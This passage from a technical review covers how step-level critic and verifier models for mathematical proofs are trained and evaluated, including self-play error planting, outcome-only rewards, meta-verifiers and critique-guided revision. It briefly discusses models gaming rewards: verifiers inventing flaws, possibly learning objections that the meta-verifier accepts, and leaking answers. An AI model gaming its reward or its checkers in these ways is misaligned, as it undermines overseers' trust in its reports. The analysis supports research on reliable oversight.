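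That overlap is a reason to be careful with the PRM800K test set, which comes from the same source as the fine-tuning examples and the human-labelled solutions. Without that set, the best critic's lead is slightly larger. It averages 68.5 over the other five sets, compared with 64.6 for the distilled DeepSeek model.

In June 2025, Yang and colleagues released two stronger critics trained on the same data. They doubled the group size to 16 critiques, added a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, and added a term to the training objective that controls how varied the critic's output is. The average score rose from 67.1 to 69.1 with human labels and from 63.5 to 64.4 with automatic ones. Despite the higher average, the critic trained with automatic labels did worse on the hardest problems, losing 3.3 points on OlympiadBench and 2.3 on Omni-MATH.

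### How much the merging contributed

Fine-tuning on merged critiques raised the score by 20 points, but the results don't show that the second critique caused the gain. The examples also had other advantages over what the base model would write: a model ten times its size wrote them, it examined one step at a time, and they were filtered using human labels. First critiques that passed the same filter would have the same advantages.

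The obvious way to test whether merging helps is to train one copy of the model on first critiques alone and another on merged critiques of the same solutions. Neither the paper nor the project's repository reports such a test. The repository lists five trained critics, all of which start from the merged examples. The test would have taken little extra work, since the researchers had both critiques for every step. It should also control for length, because a merged critique is longer and gives the model more room to work before it reaches a verdict.

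The closest evidence is from ScalePRM, where training on merged critiques instead of single ones added about two points. ScalePRM merged critiques without human labels to guide the merging, so the gain could be larger in DeepCritic. But the gain would have to be many times larger to account for most of the 20 points.

*RefCritic* (2025) gives another reason for doubt, because rewards alone can evidently produce the long critiques that merged examples are meant to teach. It trains critics by reinforcement learning without any step labels, and one critic's average output grew during training from about 500 tokens to 3,500. That critic averaged 68 on ProcessBench, and a second, which started out writing about 3,000 tokens, averaged 77.

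A model can also learn what a recheck looks like without learning when to do one. In Yang and colleagues' case study, the final critic rechecked two correct steps but checked the first wrong step only once. This is a single case, but the reward doesn't directly encourage the critic to recheck the steps that need it most.

### A game against planted errors

Human labels are expensive, and those in PRM800K cover the mistakes of older models. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to produce new errors. Its method, Self-Play Critic, trains two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against each other. One copy, the "sneaky generator", rewrites a correct step to include a subtle mistake, and the other, the critic, tries to detect it.

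The generator picks one of five kinds of error, such as a logical error or a misread condition. In the running example, it could take the correct step "20 + 12 − 4 = 28 integers qualify" and drop the subtraction. To check that the change harms the solution, another model continues several times from the original step and from the altered one. The altered step goes to the critic only if at least 75% of the continuations from the original step succeed and none from the altered step do. The critic then gets +1 for reporting the error and −1 for missing it, and the generator gets the reverse. An altered step that fails the check also counts against the generator.

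This check relies on sampled continuations, as automatic step labels do, but its threshold is much stricter, so it should mislabel few correct steps as errors. The strict threshold also excludes planted mistakes that the model writing the continuations can sometimes repair, so the critic never trains on them.

Both players start with help from human labels, and only the later rounds of the game do without them, although Chen and colleagues present the game as a way to avoid labelling steps by hand. The generator first learned from 13,000 pairs of correct and incorrect steps in PRM800K. The critic first learned from 21,800 critiques that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote and GPT-4o shortened, filtered using PRM800K's labels.

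To test the critic, the researchers took 1,700 correct and 1,700 incorrect steps from ProcessBench and showed it each step with only the earlier ones. The score is the plain average of the acceptance and detection rates:

| Critic | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.2 |
| Self-Play Critic before the game | 70.8 |
| After round 1 | 76.8 |
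| After round 2 | 77.7 |

These numbers aren't comparable to DeepCritic's lower ones. Random guessing scores 50 here, and the critic doesn't have to accept every earlier step as correct before it reaches the wrong one.

The second round worked only after the researchers had the updated generator play the original critic instead of the updated one. Against the updated critic, the generator won 13.2% of the time, which produced too few hard examples, and a critic trained on the resulting data fell to 72.0. Against the original critic, the generator won 32.5% of the time, and this data led to the final 77.7.

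The game took the critic from scoring below the model that wrote its first examples to scoring slightly above it. The improvement also carried over from planted errors to natural ones. The gain was smaller on DeltaBench, a set of long reasoning chains from models such as DeepSeek-R1, where the score rose from 54.9 to 60.5, still not far above chance.

Comparisons with an untrained critic can be misleading, because the base model's results varied widely between studies. On PRM800K, Chen and colleagues found Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct far too strict, passing 24.1% of correct steps and rejecting 81.6% of incorrect ones. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the same model was far too lenient, passing 81.7% of sound PRM800K solutions and locating 15.2% of the errors. The tasks differ, but much of the contrast probably comes from the prompts. In both cases, training may partly help by improving the balance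 between accepting correct work and catching errors, which a better prompt could also have done.

### Critiquing while solving

The model that solves the problem can also be the critic. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) train a model with 1.5 billion parameters to critique each step of its solution before writing the next. Each critique has a short reason and a score of 1 or 0.

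Training again starts with fine-tuning. GPT-5 critiqued the base model's solutions, and the researchers kept 5,056 critiques that had a sound format and a correct verdict on the final answer. Reinforcement learning then gives separate rewards for a correct final answer, a correct verdict on that answer, and following the format. It doesn't reward verdicts on earlier steps.

The researchers apply the reward for the verdict only to tokens inside critiques. Otherwise the model could earn it by writing an obviously wrong answer and marking it wrong. Every 40 updates, they switch between training the model to solve problems and training it to critique, because the two goals can require conflicting changes to the parameters.

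Without human step labels for these solutions, GPT-5-mini supplied the reference verdicts:

| Version | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps detected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 94.3% | 31.1% | 45.9 |
| Reinforcement learning without the verdict reward | 93.9% | 31.6% | 46.4 |
| Full method | 85.1% | 57.3% | 67.4 |

DeepCritic lacks this kind of controlled comparison. Rewards for solving problems left the critiques almost unchanged, while the verdict reward raised the score by 21 points even though it applied only to the last step. In a check on one of the five test sets, GPT-5-mini agreed with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 88.1% of labels, so the labels are noisy but not enough to explain a gap that large. The experiment used one small model and one random seed.

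The model's average success rate at solving problems on a single attempt also rose from 41.2% to 48.4%. This gain doesn't seem to come from the model using its critiques to correct mistakes as it works, since it scored 48.5% with critiques switched off. The critiques are also an unreliable guide to its answers, because the model still marked 57% of its wrong final answers as correct.

Xu and colleagues tried to test the model on ProcessBench, but it was too small to give an error index reliably in the required format. The 67.4 can't be compared with the similar figure for DeepCritic.

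### Rewarding only the verdict on the outcome

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a separate critic, without the fine-tuning. In its method, TIPS (thinking-induced process supervision), the critic reasons in writing about someone else's solution, then gives a verdict on each step and on the final answer. The reward is 1 if the verdict on the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Training requires an answer key but no step labels, continuations or example critiques.

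Whether this works depends on how the critic reaches its verdict. If the most reliable way to judge the answer 8/15 is to find the double counting in step 3, critiques that point it out will be rewarded more often, and GRPO will make such checks more frequent.

Fan and colleagues support this argument with an inequality:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the information that the written reasoning Z carries about the true step labels Y, beyond what is in R, the model's internal representation of the solution before it starts writing. H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the true outcome D given R. The other two terms are subtracted from it. H_b(Pₑ) grows with the critic's error rate Pₑ, as long as Pₑ is below one half, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were also known. For example, if H(D | R) is 0.9 bits,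 H_b(Pₑ) is 0.29 bits (an error rate of 5%) and H(D | Y, R) is 0.2 bits, the reasoning must carry at least 0.9 − 0.29 − 0.2 = 0.41 bits of information about the step labels beyond what is in R.

The inequality does not guarantee that the reasoning locates the error. The outcome is binary, so the right side is at most one bit, while identifying one error among ten equally likely steps takes more than three bits. Reasoning that revealed only that the solution contained an error would satisfy the inequality, so the case for TIPS as a way to locate errors depends on the experiments.

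Training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, an open reasoning model, from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. That is above GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude Opus 4.7 (79.3), which the researchers prompted as critics without training, but below o1-mini's 87.9 from 2024. The researchers also trained a score-only PRM from the related Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, using labels from sampled continuations. It reached 61.7, compared with 77.7 for the same model under TIPS.

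The gain isn't just a side effect of getting better at mathematics. Fan and colleagues also trained the Instruct model to solve problems, and compared how well each version solved the AIME 2026 competition problems with how well it found errors:

| Model | AIME 2026 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 53.3% | 63.8 |
| The same, trained to solve problems | 55.8% | 62.8 |
| The same, trained with TIPS | 53.3% | 77.7 |
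| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 80.0% | 60.3 |
| The same, trained with TIPS | 80.8% | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, untrained as a critic | 86.7% | 80.3 |

Training raised the Instruct model's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when the model wrote out its reasoning, but by only 0.7 points when it had to give its verdicts straight away. In a sample of 60 ProcessBench solutions, two annotators with doctoral-level training found that the trained Instruct model had located the first error in 47 and explained it accurately in 38 of those.

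On the same four parts of ProcessBench, DeepCritic averages 66.3, or 68.2 in the June 2025 version. TIPS scores 17 points higher, but its newer 4B reasoning model already scored 60.3 before TIPS training, while DeepCritic's base model scored 32.7, so the gap is not a fair comparison of the two methods. Still, the TIPS result shows that a recent reasoning model can score high on this benchmark without merged critiques or step labels.

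They may matter more for weaker models. Fan and colleagues also tried TIPS on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that DeepCritic starts from. Its verdicts on final answers improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then declined, perhaps because it had learned to detect that a solution was wrong without locating the error. A version of the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved on both measures and kept its gains. DeepCritic's fine-tuning stage may teach the plain model to check each step, and its reward for the exact index of the error keeps the model from being rewarded for only detecting that a solution is wrong.

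TIPS also depends on a close link between steps and outcome. That link is weaker in records of AI agents using tools, where a task can fail because of something the agent never did. On these records, training raised the share of first errors that the 4B reasoning model located only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

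## Checking whether the critique's reasons are right

A critic can correctly flag a step as wrong and still misunderstand the error. The critic that Yang and colleagues trained did this on a problem in which four consecutive positive even integers, starting with x, add up to y². It overlooked that x is even and concluded that y only has to be even. It rejected the solver's claim that y − 2 and y + 2 are both divisible by 4 as "too strong", although the claim is true.

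The problem asks for the least possible sum, so a solver who trusted this critique could reach a wrong answer. The critic's condition allows y = 4, which gives the odd number x = 1 and a sum of 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. The right answer comes from y = 6, which gives x = 6 and a sum of 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36. Then y − 2 and y + 2 are 4 and 8, as the solver's claim requires.

The step may still deserve to be marked incorrect, because the solver doesn't justify the claim. The equation 4x + 12 = y² alone shows only that (y − 2)(y + 2) is a multiple of 4, which is also true when y = 4. The solver needed to add that x is even. The product is then a multiple of 8, and since the factors differ by 4, each must be a multiple of 4. A critic that pointed out this gap would have reached the same verdict for a good reason. But the label is only a step number, so a reward based on it would be the same for both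 critiques.

### How often the reasons are wrong

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MR-GSM8K*, scored the reason separately from the step. Models had to judge solutions to grade-school problems, name the first wrong step and explain the mistake. A person or another model compared the explanation with an annotator's analysis, but only if the critic had named the right step. These are some of the results when the prompt contained no worked examples:

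| Critic | Sound solutions passed | First errors located | Errors located and explained | Share of located errors explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 69.5% | 48.8% | 46.3% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 60.1% | 26.8% | 23.8% | 89% |
| Llama3-70B | 67.6% | 38.9% | 32.7% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16.3% | 30.6% | 20.3% | 66% |
| Llama3-8B | 3.2% | 29.1% | 15.0% | 52% |

Llama3-8B located more errors than the much larger DeepSeek-V2 by rejecting almost everything. Checking the reasons a model gives removes much of the credit it would get for lucky guesses.

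The best of these models explained nearly every error it located, but the problems were easy. On the harder ProcessBench, the critic that Fan and colleagues trained accurately explained 81% of the errors it located in a small sample.

### Making the critic repair the solution

One way to test a reason is to see whether it leads to a correct solution. Tang and colleagues require the critic to correct the solution after naming the first wrong step, and give it credit only if the correction is valid. They added this rule because some critics named the right step without understanding the mistake. In a problem about handshakes, a critic picked the step the annotators had marked, but its correction gave 22 handshakes instead of 12.

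The test is more lenient about the step number, which can be off by one. Tang and colleagues found that neighbouring steps often both contribute to a mistake. For example, one solver finds a false pattern in a list of remainders in step 3 and applies it in step 4.

The critique of the even integers would fail this test if its correction relied on its own condition, since the answer would be 16. To see how much the rule matters in general, the scores of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct can be compared with those that Yang and colleagues measured without it:

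| Test set | Balanced F1, location only | Balanced F1, valid correction required |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.2 | 68.9 |
| MATH | 52.4 | 50.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.9 | 25.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 43.1 | 20.0 |

The comparison is rough, because the prompts differ and only the second column allows the index to be off by one. The scores barely change on the easier problems but fall by more than half on Omni-MATH. To correct a solution to an Olympiad problem, the critic has to solve the problem, so it can diagnose the mistake correctly and still fail. The drop therefore doesn't mean that half of the model's reasons were wrong. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 82.4 on Omni-MATH when it only had to locate errors and 38.6 under the stricter rule.

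A critic that is good at solving problems can also pass the test with a bad reason. If the critic in the even integers problem had ignored its objection and solved the problem from scratch, it could have reached 36 and got full credit. The test is therefore a better measure of whether a critic can fix a solution than of whether its stated reason is true.

Tang and colleagues also use corrections to filter training data. The model that wrote the critique checks the corrected solution, this time without a reference solution, and the critique is kept only if the model finds no errors. About 51% of the critiques passed, ranging from 92% for GSM8K problems to 27% for Olympiad problems. In a trial with 10,000 training examples, dropping this filter lowered the trained critic's error-finding score from 40.2 to 37.2. The filter probably still lets some bad critiques through, because it relies on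 a model that often approves faulty work.

### Splitting a critique into claims

Another approach is to check each statement in the critique. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents MetaCritique, which uses GPT-4 to split a critique into its smallest separate claims. Precision is the share of these claims that are true. Recall is the share of the claims in a reference critique that the critique also makes. The overall score is the F1 of precision and recall.

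The critique of the even integers could be split into five claims:

- The solver rearranged the equation correctly (true).
- y must be even (true).
- If y = 2k, then x = k² − 3 (true).
- No condition on y is needed beyond being even (false).
- y − 2 and y + 2 don't both have to be multiples of 4 (false).

The critique's precision would be 3/5, or 60%. Suppose the reference critique makes two points: the solver hasn't justified the claim, and the claim follows from x being even. The critique makes neither point, so its recall and overall score are 0. Precision alone would make the critique look mostly right, because it gives routine remarks the same weight as the false claims the verdict depends on.

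GPT-4's judgments of individual claims matched human labels 85% to 89% of the time, about as often as an additional human checker's did. But GPT-4 also writes the reference critiques, which makes the recall figures harder to trust. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, human critiques had the highest precision, 83%, against 76% for AUTO-J, an open critic model. They scored lower overall than AUTO-J's because they covered only 61% of GPT-4's points, compared with 71%. Human critiques were also much shorter, with about three claims each, while the models' critiques averaged eight. A step-level critic that identifies only the decisive mistake could lose points in the same way.

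Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, use a similar method for judges that choose the better of two responses. They compare the judge's reasons with a list of human reasons and match them one to one, so a single broad statement can't count several times. In one example, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the same advertising copy as the human expert. Of the expert's four reasons, o3 gave three, including that the other response broke the 100-character limit. o3-mini gave none of the four and instead praised the chosen response for its emoji and for a heading that described it as fewer than 100 characters, without checking the length.

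### Comparing objections with experts' notes

Kong and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on models that critique mathematics. For each of the 888 proofs in their test, experts explained any errors and marked the first fatal one, along with any recoverable errors before it. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compares the critic's objections with the experts' notes. An objection counts only if it faults the same step as the experts did, for essentially the same reason, and the proof's text supports it.

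One of the proofs argues that, of all curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 contains a recoverable slip in a sign convention. The fatal error is in step 9, where the solver treats the only candidate for a minimum as the minimum without first proving that a minimum exists. Under the grading rules, four possible critiques would score as follows:

| Critique | Grade | Score |
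|---|---|---|
| Reports both errors and nothing false | Exact match | 1 |
| Reports only the error in step 9 | Basic match | 0.75 |
| Reports only the slip in step 5 | Poor match | 0.5 |
| Accepts the proof | Wrong verdict | 0 |

The third critique rejects an invalid proof, so it would get full marks for its verdict, but it misses the error that makes the proof invalid.

Scores fell for every model when reasons counted. These are the results for four of them:

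| Critic | Invalid proofs rejected | Score on invalid proofs with reasons | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1 with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.3% | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

When reasons counted, balanced F1 fell by an average of 9.0 points across all 11 models and settings, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro moved narrowly ahead of GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the fewest invalid proofs of these four, but its score fell the least. It may have objected only to the clearest errors, which are also the easiest to explain.

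The drop from 73.3 to 55.1 means that GPT-5.5's correct rejections earned about 0.75 points on average. A poor match still earns half a point, so they could all have been basic matches, or half could have been exact matches and half poor ones. The share with poor reasons could therefore be anywhere from almost none to about half, not necessarily a quarter.

The comparison with experts' notes seems reliable, since gpt-oss-120b agreed with human assessments in 96.7% of cases. The same model scored only 55.0 on verdicts when it checked the proofs itself, so recognising a described error is much easier than finding one. But the method needs expert notes on every proof, and a critic loses credit if it finds an error the experts overlooked, as happens with disputed labels.

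Barkallah and colleagues apply a similar standard when they test critics on proofs with errors that referees have identified. GPT-5.5 reduces each known error to one specific defect, such as a false statement or a missing condition. A reported error counts only if it is the same defect. If the known defect in the even-integers solution were the missing justification, a critic that called the claim false would get no credit.

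### Rewarding true objections

Experts can write notes for a test set, but a critic produces far more critiques during training than they could check. For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues therefore trained a model to check the critiques' reasons.

Their critic, which they call a verifier, reads a whole proof, lists any issues and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or serious gap gets 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs on the same scale. If s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, the score reward is

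R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

For a proof that the expert scored 0, the verifier gets a reward of 1 if it also gives 0, 0.5 if it gives 0.5, and 0 if it gives 1. At this stage, the only other reward is R_format, which is 1 if the reply has the required form and 0 if it doesn't. Neither reward depends on whether the listed issues exist. A verifier that invents a serious flaw in a sound proof loses reward because the low score that goes with it won't match the expert's, but it can invent one in a flawed proof without losing any if its score is right.

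To close this gap, mathematicians also graded a sample of the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to reproduce the grades. It checks that each reported defect exists, that the analysis describes it accurately, and that the score fits the defects found. The grading rules are:

- If every reported defect is unfounded, the grade is 0.
- If only some are unfounded, it is 0.5.
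- If all are well founded, or the analysis reports none, it is 1. This drops to 0.5 if the wording is inaccurate or the score doesn't fit the defects.

The meta-verifier's instructions tell it to treat an analysis that reports no defects as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. Its grade, R_meta, therefore penalises false objections but not missed errors, which only the score reward can penalise. Shao and colleagues multiply the rewards, so the verifier has to do well on both:

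R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

Suppose an expert gives the solution in the running example a score of 0 because it counts four numbers twice. If every reply has the right format, the rewards would be:

| Analysis | Score given | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 counts four numbers twice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 1 is wrong because there are 19 multiples of 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
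| Both of these objections | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step 3 counts four numbers twice, but this is minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No errors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without the meta-verifier, the first three analyses would all earn 1. Averaging R_score and R_meta instead of multiplying them would give half marks to the analysis in the second row, which invents an error, and to the one in the last row, which misses an error.

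After training with the combined reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, and its scores were as accurate as before.

However, both quality figures come from the meta-verifier, whose grades were also part of the training reward. The verifier may have learned to make fewer false objections, or to make false objections that the meta-verifier tends to accept. Either would raise the average. Mathematicians could tell the two apart by grading analyses from before and after training without knowing which were which.

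The average also includes analyses that report no defects, most of which should get a 1 automatically. If these made up 40% of the total (an invented figure), the remaining analyses would have improved from 0.75 to about 0.93. The verifier could also have raised its average by dropping doubtful objections. Its unchanged accuracy on scores suggests that it didn't ignore many real errors in doing so.

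### Whether better reasons improve verdicts

Rewarding reasons didn't make the DeepSeekMath-V2 verifier's scores more accurate, but other experiments found some benefit. Kong and colleagues trained one verifier on verdicts alone and another on how well its objections matched the experts' notes. On 94 held-out proofs, the verifier trained on objections rejected 72.1% of the invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the other, and accepted slightly more of the valid ones. Balanced F1 rose from 66.4 to 69.0. With so few proofs, this difference depends on a handful of verdicts.

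Wang and colleagues found larger effects in judges that compare two responses. They multiplied a reward for the right choice by a reward for matching the human reasons, and compared this with rewarding the choice alone. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, a 14-billion-parameter model reached 79.1% accuracy with the combined reward and 70.0% with the choice reward alone. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 82.0% and 75.7%.

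Training on choices alone also made the reasons worse. The judge's match with human reasons fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues suggest that careful checking did little to increase the reward, so the model learned to rely on simpler cues. With the combined reward, the match with human reasons rose to 0.37.

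They also tried rewarding only the reasons, but the model then made choices that contradicted its reasons. This supports multiplying the rewards, as Shao and colleagues do. But choosing between two responses is a different task from checking a proof, and human annotators had already written reasons for every training example.

### Labelling proofs with confirmed objections

A meta-verifier can also help to label new proofs. As the DeepSeekMath-V2 proof writer improved, it made subtler errors that the verifier could miss in a single pass. Training the verifier to find them required more labelled proofs, and Shao and colleagues produced the labels in three stages:

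1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of the proof.
2. Each analysis that reports issues, with a score of 0 or 0.5, gets m meta-verifications. It counts as confirmed if most of them agree with its findings.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, that score becomes the label. If no analysis has a confirmed issue, the label is 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

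Suppose n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2. These numbers and the four proofs below are invented:

| Proof | Scores in the eight analyses | Checks confirming each objection, out of 5 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five 1s, three 0s | 5, 4 and 1 | 0 |
| B | Seven 1s, one 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | Seven 1s, one 0 | 4 | None |
| D | Five 1s, two 0.5s, one 0 | 5 and 4 for the 0.5s, 1 for the 0 | None |

Most analyses pass proof A, so a majority vote would accept it, but two confirmed objections are enough for a label of 0. A plain veto would fail proof B over an objection that four of five checks reject. Proof C has one confirmed objection, one fewer than the rule requires. In proof D, the checks reject the most serious objection but confirm two lesser ones, so neither 0 nor 1 is a safe label. Labelling proof A takes 23 calls, eight for the analyses and 15 for the checks.

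The method needs only a few analyses to flag a possible error, but it uses a majority vote to decide whether each flag is justified. This makes sense if confirming an error is easier than finding it, as Shao and colleagues report. For example, if each check is right 80% of the time and the checks are independent, a majority of five is right about 94% of the time.

The checks can't help when no analysis reports the error. Suppose that each of the eight analyses independently finds the fatal error in a flawed proof with the probability below, that none raises a false objection, and that the checks always confirm a real one:

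| Chance that one analysis finds the error | Labelled 0 | Discarded or sent to an expert | Labelled 1 by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 10% | 19% | 38% | 43% |

The rule therefore works much worse for the subtlest errors, which the verifier most needs to learn to catch. Each flawed proof labeled 1 would also train the next verifier to accept that kind of error.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure. The trained verifier can also act as the meta-verifier, in which case it may confirm its own mistakes. An expert review of proofs labelled 1 would be especially useful, because these would include any proof with an error that every analysis missed.

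## Using critiques to select, correct and reward solutions

A critic that scores well against human labels is useful only if its critiques lead to better solutions. The critic can help choose among several solutions, identify what a solver should fix, or supply the reward that trains the solver. Its mistakes have different consequences in each case.

### Selecting among solutions

A common way to improve a solver's answer is to sample several solutions and take the most frequent answer. A critic can remove the solutions it rejects before the vote. Suppose a solver attempts the running example eight times. Four solutions count the shared numbers twice and give 8/15, three give the right answer, 7/15, and one gives something else. A plain vote picks 8/15. If the critic rejects three of the four double-counted solutions and passes the three right ones, 7/15 wins by three votes to one.

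With many samples, the right answer beats its closest rival if

pA > qB,

where p and q are the shares of solutions that give the right answer and the most popular wrong one, and A and B are the fractions of each that the critic passes. In the example, p is 3/8 and q is 4/8, so a critic that passes 84% of the right solutions has to pass fewer than 63% of the double-counted ones. A critic that passes both kinds at the same rate only throws votes away at random, which makes a small vote less reliable. The worst critic for this purpose is one that makes the solver's favourite mistake itself, because it removes right answers and keeps wrong ones.

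Yang and colleagues tested this filtering with two solvers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on MATH500 (500 problems from the MATH dataset) and the 60 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. If the critic rejected every solution to a problem, the vote used all of them. For most sample sizes, their best trained critic improved the vote more than the other critics did. With the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the critic, filtering sometimes made the vote worse. They don't investigate why, but this model had found only 22% of first errors in their other tests. When it checked the smaller solver's solutions, it was also judging its own work, so it probably repeated many of the same mistakes.

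Critics can also hurt selection by answer when they reject lucky solutions, which reach the right answer despite a wrong step. ProcessBench counts such a rejection as correct, but it removes a vote for the right answer. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, about half of the solutions with right answers contain a wrong step. A perfect critic could discard them with little harm because it would also discard nearly every wrong answer, but a middling critic might make selection worse by doing so.

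### Correcting a solution

The system can return a rejected solution to the solver with the critique instead of discarding it. Yang and colleagues had each solver write one solution per problem and revise only those that the critic rejected. For each revision, they gave the solver a warning that its solution might have problems, followed by the critique and a request for a refined version.

These are the results on MATH500, with the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the trained critic that started from it:

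| Solver | Critic | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Untrained | 0.8% | 2.6% | 74.0% | 72.2% |
| 7B | Trained | 4.6% | 1.4% | 74.0% | 77.2% |
| 72B | Untrained | 1.6% | 2.4% | 77.0% | 76.2% |
| 72B | Trained | 7.0% | 2.0% | 77.0% | 82.0% |

The repaired and spoiled rates are shares of all 500 problems, so they understate how often a solver repairs a wrong answer. With the trained critic, the 7B solver repaired 23 of its 130 wrong answers, or 18%, and spoiled 7 of its 370 right ones, or 2%. The 72B solver repaired 35 of 115, or 30%, and spoiled 10 of 385. The larger solver presumably makes better use of the same critique.

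The solvers lost few right answers, considering how often this critic raises false alarms. It rejected about 18% of sound solutions on average in the error-finding tests. If its rate on MATH500 was similar, the solvers must have kept or rederived most of their right answers after a mistaken critique. A false alarm therefore does less harm in correction than in selection, where it removes the solution.

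Accuracy fell when the untrained critic's comments led to second attempts, which suggests that a second attempt doesn't help without a useful critique. This isn't a clean control, because the two critics rejected different solutions. A better control would tell the solver to try again on the same rejected solutions without showing it the critique.

Yang and colleagues see the 72B result as a sign that a weak model can supervise a stronger one. But the small critic first learned from critiques generated by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so some of its feedback to the large solver may have come from that same model.

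The differences on AIME are too small to support any ranking. With the trained critic, the 7B solver improved from 6.7% to 11.7%, which is three more problems out of 60, and the 72B solver went from seven right answers to nine, correcting three wrong answers and changing one right answer to a wrong one. Even with the untrained critic, each solver got one more problem right.

#### Answer leakage

The two solvers scored higher still with critiques from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the strongest rival critic, reaching 80.0% and 83.4% on MATH500. But although this critic was instructed to stop at the first error and not give the answer, it often continued to the end of the problem and gave the correct answer, which the solver could then copy. Yang and colleagues call this answer leakage and list these results separately because they partly measure how well the critic solves problems itself.

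Yang and colleagues' own critic also leaks the answer in their case study. The problem asks for the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5, and the critique of step 3 calculates it and states that it is "1, not 3". A solver that received this critique would already have the answer. Yang and colleagues don't report how often this happens, so leakage may also explain some of the trained critic's gains.

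No sharp line separates a helpful correction from a leaked answer. In the running example, the correction "Subtract 4 for the numbers on both lists" leaves the solver only a subtraction and a division, yet it is what a good critique should contain. One could still remove any final answer from the critiques before the solver sees them, and measure how much of the gain remains. If the critic is better at math than the solver, someone who only wants right answers may not care whether the critiques leak them. But a solver that copies answers from a weaker critic loses the benefit of its own greater ability.

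### Searching over many proofs

Selection and correction can alternate. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues run DeepSeekMath-V2 in a loop in which one model writes the proofs and also critiques them:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and 64 separate analyses of each, every analysis ending in a score.
2. The system keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
3. It pairs each of them with eight of its analyses, chosen at random but with priority for those that report problems.
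4. The model writes a revised proof for each pair, and the new proofs join the pool.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until a proof passes all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds. Because the ranking uses averages rather than requiring every check to pass, a promising proof with a known flaw can stay in the pool long enough for the model to repair it.

The first pool takes 64 calls to write the proofs and 4,096 to check them. Each later round produces 512 revised proofs. If each of those also gets 64 analyses, a round takes more than 33,000 calls, and a problem that runs for all 16 rounds requires over half a million.

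Mathematicians marked the highest-scoring proofs. The system got 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. On the problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. This is more useful than presenting a false proof as correct, though identifying the faults evidently wasn't enough for the system to fix them.

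These scores are for the whole system, and Shao and colleagues don't report what it would score with the same number of proofs but no critiques, or with critiques used only for ranking. They tested correction separately, in a simpler loop where the model assesses its own proof and revises it up to seven times. Average scores on shortlisted IMO problems rose as they allowed more revisions. However, those scores came from their own verifier, which had also supplied the rewards for training the proof writer, so the expert marking is stronger evidence.

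Huang and colleagues ran a much cheaper loop on the 2025 IMO problems. Gemini 3 Pro writes a solution, a verifier checks it, and the model revises it until the verifier accepts. They compared direct solving with two versions of the loop, one using a veto with 12 checks of the whole proof and the other using four rounds of progressively smaller pieces. The researchers marked each final solution out of 7:

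| Problem | Direct | Loop with 12 whole-proof checks | Loop with progressive checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
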